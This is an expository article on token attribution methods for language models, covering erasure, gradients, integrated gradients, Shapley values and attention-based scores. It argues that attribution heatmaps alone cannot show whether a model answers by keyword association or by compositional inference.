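# Token Attribution as Evidence That Language Models Answer by Keyword Association Rather Than Compositional Inference

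## The claim, and what would have to be true for token scores to support it

Large language models are neural networks that read text and compute the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Token attribution is a family of methods that give each token in the text a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. People use these attribution scores to debug prompts and to check where an answer came from.

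When a few words in a question have high scores and the rest score close to zero, some researchers also infer that the model works by keyword association, meaning that it produces an answer because that answer often occurs with those words, regardless of how the words are related in this question. The rival account is compositional inference, in which the model combines the parts of the input according to their relations, often through an intermediate result.

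Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) made an early version of the claim in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*. They studied systems that answered questions about images, tables and passages of text, and concluded that all of them ignored important parts of the question. Oh (2023) made a related claim about Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*. The paper's regression experiments suggest that next-word predictions rest primarily, but not only, on collocational associations (which words often occur together), followed by grammatical dependencies and links between expressions that refer to the same thing.

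### From tokens to a heatmap

A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while a rarer word such as "tokenizer" may split into "token" and "izer". The model turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within the layers, components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at the last position can come to reflect the whole text before it. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) gives the last step compactly. Write f(x) for the final vector that the model computes from the text x, and g(y) for an output vector that the model stores for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is then

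p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The product f(x) · g(y) is the token's logit. Only differences between logits matter: a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation, so each new token depends on the prompt and also on whatever the model has already written.

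Both hypotheses fit this formula, because the vector f(x) could be little more than a pooled record of each word's usual associations, or it could contain the worked-out answer to the question. Researchers therefore look for evidence elsewhere.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input, an output and a list of parts of the input, and returns one number per part. The number should reflect the part's influence on the output, and a part is influential if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. Some methods estimate this influence by deleting tokens, and others use the model's gradients.

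A heatmap shows token scores as shading. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) describes a tool in which the user clicks on one or more output tokens and the tool shades the preceding text, using darker shading for tokens that were more important to the selected output. A heatmap is therefore always specific to the selected output, and selecting a different one can change the shading.

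Mudrakarta and colleagues present a heatmap that shows why the associative reading is appealing. Their image system correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" about a photograph. Only a few words, among them "how" and "bricks", had high scores. The researchers then edited the low-scoring words. The system still answered "very" when they asked how spherical the bricks were, and again when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking. This was a pre-Transformer network choosing among 3,000 stock answers, so we can't draw direct conclusions about current models from it. The edits are also more persuasive than the heatmap, which only suggests that the system made little use of most of the words.

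### What each hypothesis predicts

The two accounts come apart most cleanly on sentences that share all their words. Suppose a model has to continue each of these:

- The farmer sued the plumber. The defendant was the
- The plumber sued the farmer. The defendant was the

A compositional model completes "The farmer sued the plumber. The defendant was the" with "plumber" and "The plumber sued the farmer. The defendant was the" with "farmer", because the defendant is the person who was sued. An associative model relies on keywords, which are the same in both prompts. If "plumber" appears near "defendant" more often than "farmer" does in its training text, the model will answer "plumber" both times and be right once by chance.

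If the test only swaps the nouns in "The farmer sued the plumber", a model could pass by always naming the second person mentioned, whoever sued whom. "The plumber was sued by the farmer" would catch this, because the defendant is still the plumber but now comes first. A fair test therefore has to include sentences that use the same words to reverse the relation, as well as sentences that express the original relation in different wording.

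Models do use crude rules of this sort. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, gave models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, where the order of the names should not matter. Order affected the answers more than either of the other surface cues they measured, which were the fame of the two items and their association with words like "longest". One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model was biased toward. Sensitivity to order therefore does not by itself show that a model is answering by compositional inference.

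The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone able to understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that this is evidence of structured representations in the mind. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) trace the idea that reversible sentences reveal structure to this argument, but they warn against inferring mechanism from behaviour. For example, certain animals passed a test of the concepts "same" and "different" by responding only to how varied a set of items was. A failed test is also ambiguous, because one part of a system may represent the relation properly while a later part spoils the output.

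In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the role-reversal design to the vectors inside four models (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon). They compared "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive sentence describing the same event and with the reversed sentence, "the author saved the lawyer". In all four models, the original was closer to the reversed sentence than to the passive one, while human raters judged the passive one closer. Some attention heads in BERT, the only model whose heads the study examined, tracked who acted on whom, but this information had only a weak influence on the overall representation. These models are old and fairly small, and distances between vectors don't directly show how a model would answer a question.

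Negation gives a second contrast. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) begins with a prompt that association handles well, "The Colosseum is in the country of". "Colosseum" and "country" each independently make "Italy" more likely, so adding their contributions is enough. Adding fails for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", because "not" doesn't make any particular animal more likely and matters only through its effect on "amphibian". A purely associative model should answer as if "not" were absent.

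A model that relied purely on association would keep nearly all its answers when questions were negated, one that composed reliably would change nearly all of them, and actual models do something in between. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated that answer under negation in 37 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48 percent of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60 percent. Across all eight models, at least 87 percent of the changed answers stayed in the right category, for instance by naming another city.

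The conclusion also depends on what is measured. Zhou and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts with two candidate answers each. Accuracy was 92 percent or better without negation and between 45 and 58 percent with it, as if the models didn't register "not". But in 95 to 98 percent of pairs, adding the negation shifted the balance between the two candidates in the right direction, often by too little to change the winner. Zhou and colleagues explain this by two mechanisms working at once: one that processes negation properly, and a shortcut that reaches the right answer on ordinary questions without the reasoning they were meant to require. Attribution scores usually measure shifts in probability, so "not" can receive a score even when the model answers the prompt incorrectly.

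Scrambling word order is the most familiar test and probably the easiest to misread. *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) examines models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and describes three ways a model might respond to scrambled sentences. It might treat them as meaningless and always answer "neutral", try to make sense of them, or answer as though they had not been scrambled. Keyword association predicts the third. But word order is often redundant, so a compositional reader can still work out who did what from other cues. *Out of Order* (2020) cites studies in which people also coped with scrambled sentences, especially when one interpretation was much more plausible than the others. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy, 2024) found that models' predictions on SST-2, a sentiment task, almost always stayed the same after scrambling.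 On the inference task RTE, agreement with the original prediction fell to near chance where scrambling destroyed more of the information. Unchanged answers after scrambling therefore support keyword association only when the correct answer depends on word order, as it does with the farmer and the plumber.

Some evidence suggests that a model's layers also differ in this respect. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports how closely the internal representations of different models match. The similarity was 0.47 when both models were given the same intact sentences and 0.44 when one received paraphrases. It dropped to 0.22 when one received scrambled versions, about the same as for a bare list of words. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences matched nearly as well as intact ones. Early layers seem to encode mostly which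 words are present, and structure seems to matter more in later layers.

### From a heatmap to a mechanism

None of these tests needs an attribution score. To get from a heatmap to the conclusion that a model answers by keyword association, one needs an argument with three premises:

1. The scores are faithful to the way the output depends on the tokens.
2. The high-scoring tokens are keywords, in the sense that they often occur together with the answer.
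3. This pattern of scores is more likely if the model associates than if it composes.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw the standard distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. For the same reason, they hold that human judgement of an explanation's quality can't establish its faithfulness.

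Keyword heatmaps are unusually prone to this confusion because they look right to nearly everybody. Where a sceptic sees a model relying on a few words, an admirer sees one that has found the words that matter. People can also misread the shading. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, 2022) found that factors other than the scores distort laypeople's interpretation, and *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that the marking of neighbouring words changes how important a word seems.

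The first premise requires only that the scores match how much the output depends on the tokens, not that they capture the model's whole reasoning. This can be tested. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and record how far the log-probability of the original output falls. They also remove random subsets and check whether the summed scores predict the effects. The scores must be for the model's own output, though. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, computed token scores for a probe, a small classifier that they trained on a model's internal activations to recognise relations such as "child of". Only a small fraction of the probe's errors looked like reliance on surface wording. As they point out, such scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's internal computation.

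The form of the scores is also a problem. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heatmap explanations assume linearity, meaning that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. They do not endorse this assumption. The independence assumption suits the Colosseum prompt but fits "not an amphibian" badly.

The second premise needs a definition of "keyword" that doesn't depend on the scores. Otherwise every high-scoring token counts as a keyword and the premise is empty. In the image question-answering system that Mudrakarta and colleagues studied, generic words such as "there", "what", "how" and "doing" most often scored high, while informative nouns often scored very low. The researchers suspected that the system used the generic words to determine the type of answer and the image to choose the answer itself. Relying on generic words in this way would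 be a shortcut, but a different one from linking "Colosseum" to "Italy".

The third premise carries most of the weight. In terms of odds:

odds of association after seeing the scores = odds before × P(scores | association) / P(scores | composition).

Suppose keyword-heavy scores would appear 90 percent of the time under association and 80 percent of the time under composition. Someone who began at even odds between the two should then put the probability of association at about 53 percent after seeing such scores. If they appeared only 10 percent of the time under composition, that probability would be 90 percent. These figures are invented, and the published heatmaps do not provide real ones. A compositional model also has to read "farmer", "sued" and "plumber" to find the defendant, and the two hypotheses can even produce identical scores.

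Finally, the premises can hold for one model or task and fail for another. Jacovi and Goldberg expect faithfulness to vary in this way, and would grade it by model, task and even region of the input rather than call a method simply faithful or unfaithful. Reliance on associations varies too. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) compared two multilingual models on scrambled text and found differences large enough that claims about "the model" have to specify which one.

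Lehmann and colleagues measured such a mixture directly. They asked ten models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare pairs of items and separately to state the numbers involved, such as the two rivers' lengths. The models often contradicted their own numbers, even where those numbers would have given the right answer. For the smallest models, a simple statistical predictor using only surface cues matched the choices better than the models' own numbers did. The 32-billion-parameter models relied on their numbers more, particularly where the numbers were reliable. When allowed to write out intermediate reasoning before answering, models of every size relied more on their numbers.

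## How attribution scores are computed

A researcher first chooses a number to explain, F(x), usually the logit or probability of the token that the model produced. Here x is the whole input and x_i is the vector for its i-th token. Attribution methods estimate how F depends on each x_i, and they differ mainly in how they alter the input. Gradient methods consider only tiny changes to the real prompt, erasure removes a token, and other methods combine results from many partial prompts. Two methods can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same model, prompt and output even if neither contains an error.

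### Erasure

Erasure is the most direct method. The researcher runs the model on the full prompt, removes one token, runs the model again and records the difference:

erasure score of token i = F(x) − F(x without token i).

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". If removing "dog" lowered the probability of "barking" from 0.30 to 0.10 (invented figures), "dog" would score 0.20. A negative score means the token made the output less likely.

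Researchers remove tokens in several ways. Yin and Neubig replace the token's vector with zeros. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, block attention to the token in every layer, so that the other tokens keep their positions. Another method is to delete the word from the text, which shifts everything after it and often leaves the sentence ungrammatical. In each case, the output may change partly because the model was not trained on such inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raised this concern about images with altered pixels, and it applies equally to text with tokens removed.

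Scoring a prompt of n tokens for a single output token takes n + 1 runs of the model, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,001 runs.

### Gradients

A token's vector may contain thousands of numbers. The gradient ∇_i F lists, for each of them, how fast F changes when that number increases slightly. The simplest gradient score is the overall size of this list:

gradient norm of token i = ‖∇_i F(x)‖,

where the bars stand for either the sum of the absolute values or the length of the vector. The result is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raised or lowered the output. Input times gradient can. It multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the token's vector and adds up the products:

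input × gradient of token i = ∇_i F(x) · x_i.

If F were a straight-line function of x_i, this product would exactly equal the drop in F from setting x_i to zero. Input times gradient is therefore an estimate of the effect of erasure, and it takes little compute because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the tokens at once. In one example, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, timed the ordinary forward pass at 0.069 seconds and the backward pass at 0.027 seconds.

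The estimate can fail badly when F is curved. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient score is zero, even though moving x back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which uses token scores to steer models away from false or toxic answers, describes the same problem in language models. When a model is confident, the gradient can be small even for a token that was critical to its decision.

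### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to get around flat regions. The researcher chooses a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input. A number α marks the position on this line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The method averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

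integrated gradient of token i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i F(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Suppose there is only one token, its vector is a single number x, and F(x) = x / (1 + x). This function is smooth, climbs quickly at first and then levels off. Take 0 as the baseline and 4 as the input, so that F rises from 0 to 0.8. The slope of F is 1 / (1 + x)², which is 1 at the baseline but only 0.04 at the input. Input times gradient gives 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, a fifth of the real change. Integrated gradients gives

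4 × ∫₀¹ 1 / (1 + 4α)² dα = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8,

which is the whole of it.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With four points, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the slopes are 0.25, 0.111, 0.063 and 0.04. Their average is 0.116, which gives a score of 0.46. Twenty points give 0.71 and a hundred give 0.78. The scores have to add up to 0.8, so four points were too few. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check and report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. Each point requires its own forward and backward pass. Nguyen and colleagues used only five points for text models, which would give 0.51 in this example. That may be accurate enough for picking out the three most influential tokens in each direction, which was all they needed.

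The match is guaranteed for any number of tokens and almost any network:

sum of all scores = F(x) − F(x′).

This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as giving a score's size and sign their meaning. A token with a score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 of the change in F, but a gradient norm of 0.3 can't be interpreted this way.

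Integrated gradients also satisfies several other axioms:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and F differs between them, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- **Dummy.** A feature that F doesn't depend on gets a score of zero.
- **Linearity.** If one network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
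- **Symmetry.** Two features that are interchangeable in F, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

Plain gradients violate sensitivity, as the flat function showed. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing establishes that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, always satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance together. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. These results endorse the straight-line method less strongly than they seem to, because each such uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. The axioms also contain nothing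 about language, so they can't guarantee that the points along the line resemble text.

Integrated gradients is implementation-invariant, so it gives identical scores to two networks that agree on every possible input, even if one looks up its answers in an enormous table and the other works them out. This property is poorly suited to studying mechanism. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) notes that methods whose scores depend on the implementation are another option. Methods that use a model's attention weights are of this kind.

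### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a prompt, the players are the tokens. Start with every token at its baseline value and restore them one at a time in some order, crediting each token with the change in F when it returns. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

Shapley value of token i = average over all orders of [F(earlier tokens and i) − F(earlier tokens)].

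Completeness holds here too, but the credit can be divided differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which F is the smaller of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). If x₁ is restored first, F stays at 0 until x₂ is restored, so x₂ gets the full credit of 1. If x₂ is restored first, x₁ gets it. Averaging over the two orders gives each ½. On the straight line used by integrated gradients, x₁ is always the smaller number, so only changes in x₁ affect F and x₁ gets all the credit. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

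Ten tokens can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, so researchers sample some of them. The popular SHAP software uses further approximations. Each sampled order still takes about as many runs of the model as there are tokens, and many of the partial prompts, such as "Can the from", are unlike a model's usual input.

### Surrogate models

Random partial prompts can also serve as data for a simple model that predicts the effect of removing text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took this approach in ContextCite, a 2024 method for finding which parts of a supplied document an answer relied on. It works as follows:

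1. Divide the document into n parts, which may be sentences or single tokens.
2. Keep or remove each part at random, and record how probable the model's original answer is given what remains.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit weights w₁ to w_n so that w₁v₁ + … + w_n v_n predicts the recorded results, where v_i is 1 if part i was present and 0 if it was not.

The weight w_i is the score of part i. Unlike single-token erasure, this procedure measures each part against many backgrounds. Because the formula is a plain sum, it treats the parts as independent, as a heatmap does, but the researcher can check the formula against new removals. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because each new answer needs a new surrogate and so a new set of runs.

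### Attention weights

The model already computes attention weights, so using them instead as attribution scores requires no extra computation. For each position, a head's weights add up to 1 and set how much it copies from that position and from each earlier one. However, a large weight doesn't show what the head copied or whether later layers used it. Above the first layer, the vector at a position also already contains information from other tokens.

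Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights are poor explanations. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' summary, the weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance, and could often be changed without much effect on the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a decision can have more than one valid explanation, so a second set of weights with the same output doesn't refute the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input, which doesn't show that a trained model would produce such weights. The dispute mostly concerned small recurrent networks with a single layer of attention, which are far simpler than a Transformer with many heads in every layer.

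For current models the question has become which heads to trust. Averaging over all heads predicts the effects of removal well for some models and badly for others. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the model Phi-3.5-mini reads a football report and lists the distances of a kicker's three field goals. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Their AT2 method instead learns a coefficient θ for every head:

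AT2 score of part i = Σ θ_h × (attention of head h to part i), summed over all heads h.

Fitting AT2's coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer took less than half the time of a single run, and the scores were about as accurate as those of a surrogate fitted to that answer with many removals. Attention weights can thus be informative about influence, but AT2 uses the removals to determine which weights are informative.

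*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also uses attention weights, but to divide the model's computation among the input tokens. It holds the weights fixed, splits each internal vector into one part per input token, and carries the parts through all the layers. The parts add up exactly to the final logit, though other divisions could give the same total. When a neuron responds to several tokens together, DePass divides its output among them by a formula that Hong and colleagues chose and compared with alternatives. Oh's token-wise decomposition is a similar method. Because the attention weights are fixed, a token's score leaves out its influence on where the model attends. If a word like "sued" matters mainly by directing attention to the right person, its score could be too low, and the attribution map would look more like keyword association than it should.

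### Why one token rather than another

Predicting the next word involves several decisions, and an ordinary attribution score combines them. When Yin and Neubig computed input times gradient for "barking" as the next word after "Can you stop the dog from", the highest score typically went to the last token, here "from". That score reflects the grammar, since "from" has to be followed by a word ending in "-ing" here, but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking".

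Their contrastive scores replace F with the difference between two outputs. If F_y is the model's output for the token y and F_z is its output for an alternative z, the contrastive version of erasure is

[F_y(x) − F_y(x without i)] − [F_z(x) − F_z(x without i)].

When the score explains the difference in F between two tokens, evidence that favours both equally cancels out. For example, "dog" is the word that favours "barking" over "crying", but "stop" is the word that favours "barking" over "walking". If F is a logit, the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. Input times gradient and integrated gradients can also be applied to this difference. The gradient norm requires subtracting the gradients before taking the norm, because the difference between two norms isn't the norm of the difference.

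Yin and Neubig tested these scores on pairs of sentences where a known word decides which continuation is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 types of sentence, contrastive scores for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo generally identified the deciding word better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

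Ten graduate students also tried to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without attribution scores, 64.0 percent with ordinary input times gradient, and 65.6 percent with the contrastive version. The gain is statistically significant but small. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students were right 52 percent of the time even with contrastive scores, little better than chance. They seem to have relied largely on their own idea of the right answer.

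The alternative matters a great deal when somebody reads a heatmap as evidence of keyword association. In "The farmer sued the plumber. The defendant was the", an ordinary score for "plumber" combines evidence that the next word is a noun, that it refers to a person, and that it refers to the plumber in particular. Only the last is relevant to whether the model inferred who sued whom. Contrasting "plumber" with the alternative "farmer" removes most of the other two. An ordinary heatmap dominated by "defendant" may show little more than that the model recognised the topic.

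### From word pieces to words

Attribution methods produce scores for tokens, or for the individual numbers in a token's vector, but readers want scores for words. Nguyen and colleagues sum the scores within each token, which preserves the sign and, for integrated gradients, completeness. Liu and colleagues instead take the length of the vector of scores. If a token's two components have scores of +0.5 and −0.5, the token's score is 0 by the first rule and 0.71 by the second.

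The method used to combine token scores into word scores can also change which word ranks highest. Suppose "token" and "izer" score 0.2 each and the single token "fast" scores 0.3. Adding the scores for "tokenizer" gives 0.4 and ranks it above "fast", but taking the larger of its two scores ranks it below. If scores can't be negative, as with gradient norms, addition favours words with many tokens. These are often rare, specific words that people recognise as keywords.

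With erasure, a researcher can remove a whole word at once, and the resulting score may differ from the sum of the scores for removing each piece separately. To score whole examples in a prompt, Ye and colleagues summed the token scores for their gradient methods but erased each example as a unit.

### The baseline and the path

Integrated gradients scores measure how each token contributes to the change in output between the baseline and the input, so changing the baseline changes the scores. In the example with F(x) = x / (1 + x), moving the baseline from 0 to 1 reduces the score from 0.8 to 0.3, because F is already 0.5 at the new baseline. Any token that is the same in the baseline and the input scores zero, because the method multiplies the token's average gradient by the difference between the two.

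An all-black picture is a natural baseline for images and is itself a valid image. Text has no obvious equivalent, so researchers use zero vectors, mask or padding tokens, or an empty question. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. For text they chose zero vectors, though they acknowledged that these are not a valid input. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a zero vector represents the least important word possible. They tried this on the text networks of 2017, before large Transformer language models existed.

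Liu and colleagues studied how Llama-3.2, a Transformer, behaves as its input moves from zero vectors to a real prompt. They compared integrated gradients with their own method, Semantic Scope, which is the gradient norm of the chosen token's logit at the real input. In one example, the model predicted that a person was "liberal", and Semantic Scope highlighted "Columbia". Integrated gradients gave so much weight to the beginning of the prompt that "Columbia" hardly stood out.

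The gradients change along the path from the baseline to the real prompt. Near the baseline, at about α = 0.01, the input is close to zero vectors and unlike anything in the training data. The scores there are concentrated on the first few positions and fall roughly exponentially after them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of Transformers to attend heavily to the earliest tokens whatever they contain. The gradients near the baseline are also large, so they dominate the total. Further along, the highest values often belong to function words such as "and". The pattern resembles the one at the real prompt only near the end of the path. The scores can satisfy completeness by adding up perfectly even when most of the total comes from inputs no user would type.

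Liu and colleagues tested this more generally by removing the 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with the highest scores and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one of stories and one of German–English translations. For Llama-3.2 3B on the stories, the average fall was 0.69 with integrated gradients, 1.16 with Semantic Scope and 0.23 with randomly chosen tokens. They conclude that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models and takes about 20 times as much computation as Semantic Scope.

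Their own results are more mixed than that. Integrated gradients beat Semantic Scope in five of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, including all four with Qwen2.5 models, and had the best result of any method for Gemma-3 4B on translation. The choice of replacement for removed tokens also affected the comparison. For Gemma-3 1B on the stories, Semantic Scope led integrated gradients by 1.64 to 0.69 when the replacements were zero vectors, but both scored about 0.8 when they were padding tokens. For Llama-3.2 3B, Semantic Scope kept its lead with either replacement. It seems that the straight path from zero can seriously distort a heatmap, and that the amount of distortion depends on the model.

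Liu and colleagues also tested two scores that do not depend on the correct token. Fisher Scope measures how strongly each input token affects the model's whole probability distribution, and Temperature Scope measures how strongly it affects the model's confidence. In most cases these did as well as or better than scores computed for the correct token. The tokens that most influence an answer may therefore influence the prediction in general, without being particularly associated with that answer.

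## What a score per token can and cannot express

An attribution method that had no trouble with baselines or unnatural inputs would still reduce the model's behaviour on a prompt to one number per token. Even if each token can only be present or absent, a 10-token prompt has 1,024 versions, and the model may give a different output for each. Ten scores can't record all of these outputs. Much of the information they lose is about how tokens act together, which is what distinguishes compositional inference from keyword association.

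### Three models with the same scores

Take a prompt of two tokens, and let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is absent. One model adds up separate pieces of evidence, and another needs both tokens at once:

- Additive: F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂) / 2
- Conjunctive: F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂

If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), F rises from 0 to 1 in both models.

The integrated gradients score for x₁ is the average slope of the model's output with respect to x₁ on the straight path between these points. In the additive model, this slope is ½ everywhere. In the conjunctive model, it equals x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, so its average is also ½. Both models also give each token a Shapley value of ½. In the conjunctive model, the token restored second gets the full credit of 1, and each token is second in half of the orders.

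Erasure gives a different result. Removing one token lowers the additive model's output from 1 to ½ and the conjunctive model's output from 1 to 0, so each token scores ½ in the first case and 1 in the second. The clearest difference is in the interaction, the part of the effect that the tokens have only jointly:

interaction = F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0).

This equals 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 for the additive model and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the conjunctive one. The table also includes a redundant model, F = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, for which either token alone is enough.

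| | Additive | Conjunctive | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one token | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, each token | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value, each token | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Erasure, each token | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore produce the same heatmap for three models that work quite differently. Erasure distinguishes them here, because its scores add up to 2 in the conjunctive model although the output changed by only 1. In a longer prompt, such discrepancies can cancel. For example, the model F = ½x₁x₂ + ½(x₃ + x₄ − x₃x₄) is half conjunctive and half redundant, and erasing one token at a time gives scores of ½, ½, 0 and 0. An additive model that uses only the first two tokens can have the same scores and the same total change in output.

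### High scores on keywords fit both hypotheses

A compositional reasoner depends on the keywords because they are the parts it combines, and a faithful attribution method should give them high scores. An associative model depends on them too, so high scores on keywords fit either hypothesis.

In the odds formula, P(scores | association) and P(scores | composition) are then nearly equal, so seeing the heatmap hardly changes the odds. They are exactly equal for integrated gradients and Shapley values in the two-token example.

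A sceptic can make a better argument from low scores. If "sued" or "not" scored close to zero, the model would seem to be ignoring a word that composition needs. But with complete methods, the output can depend on a token that scores zero, so the sceptic has to check separately whether the model ignores the word. Mudrakarta and colleagues, who argued this way about their image system, checked by editing the low-scoring words.

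In an invented example, suppose that a model's output for the answer "frog" is F = x₁ + ½x₂ − x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 if "amphibian" is present and 0 if it is absent, and x₂ is the same for "not". Adding "not" raises the output from 0 to 0.5 when "amphibian" is absent and lowers it from 1 to 0.5 when "amphibian" is present. The Shapley value averages these two effects and gives "not" a score of 0, as do integrated gradients. A heatmap of these scores would make the model appear to ignore negation, even though deleting "not" from the full prompt would double the output.

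### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity means that if F is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the same score as it would for its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Plain gradients and single-token erasure are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

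The proof treats reading an attribution score as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how a model's output changes when one feature changes by at most δ and the others stay fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the output doesn't change, and the alternative that it changes by at least ε. The user sees only the scores and applies some rule for rejecting the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects it when the alternative is true. Each probability is calculated for the model that makes it lowest, because the user doesn't know which model produced the scores.

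Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½. Someone who always rejects the null hypothesis has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The theorem establishes that no rule based on complete and linear scores can beat this trade-off:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Suppose three models each take one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and all three output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the first model has a slope of 0, the second a slope of 1 and the third a slope of −1. Between 0 and 0.8, each follows the straight line that connects it to the baseline. Completeness requires the score to be F(1) − F(0) = 0.5 for all three, so the score can't show whether increasing the feature slightly would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The general proof likewise takes any two kinds of behaviour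 near the input and adjusts the models further away until their scores match. Linearity extends the construction to many features.

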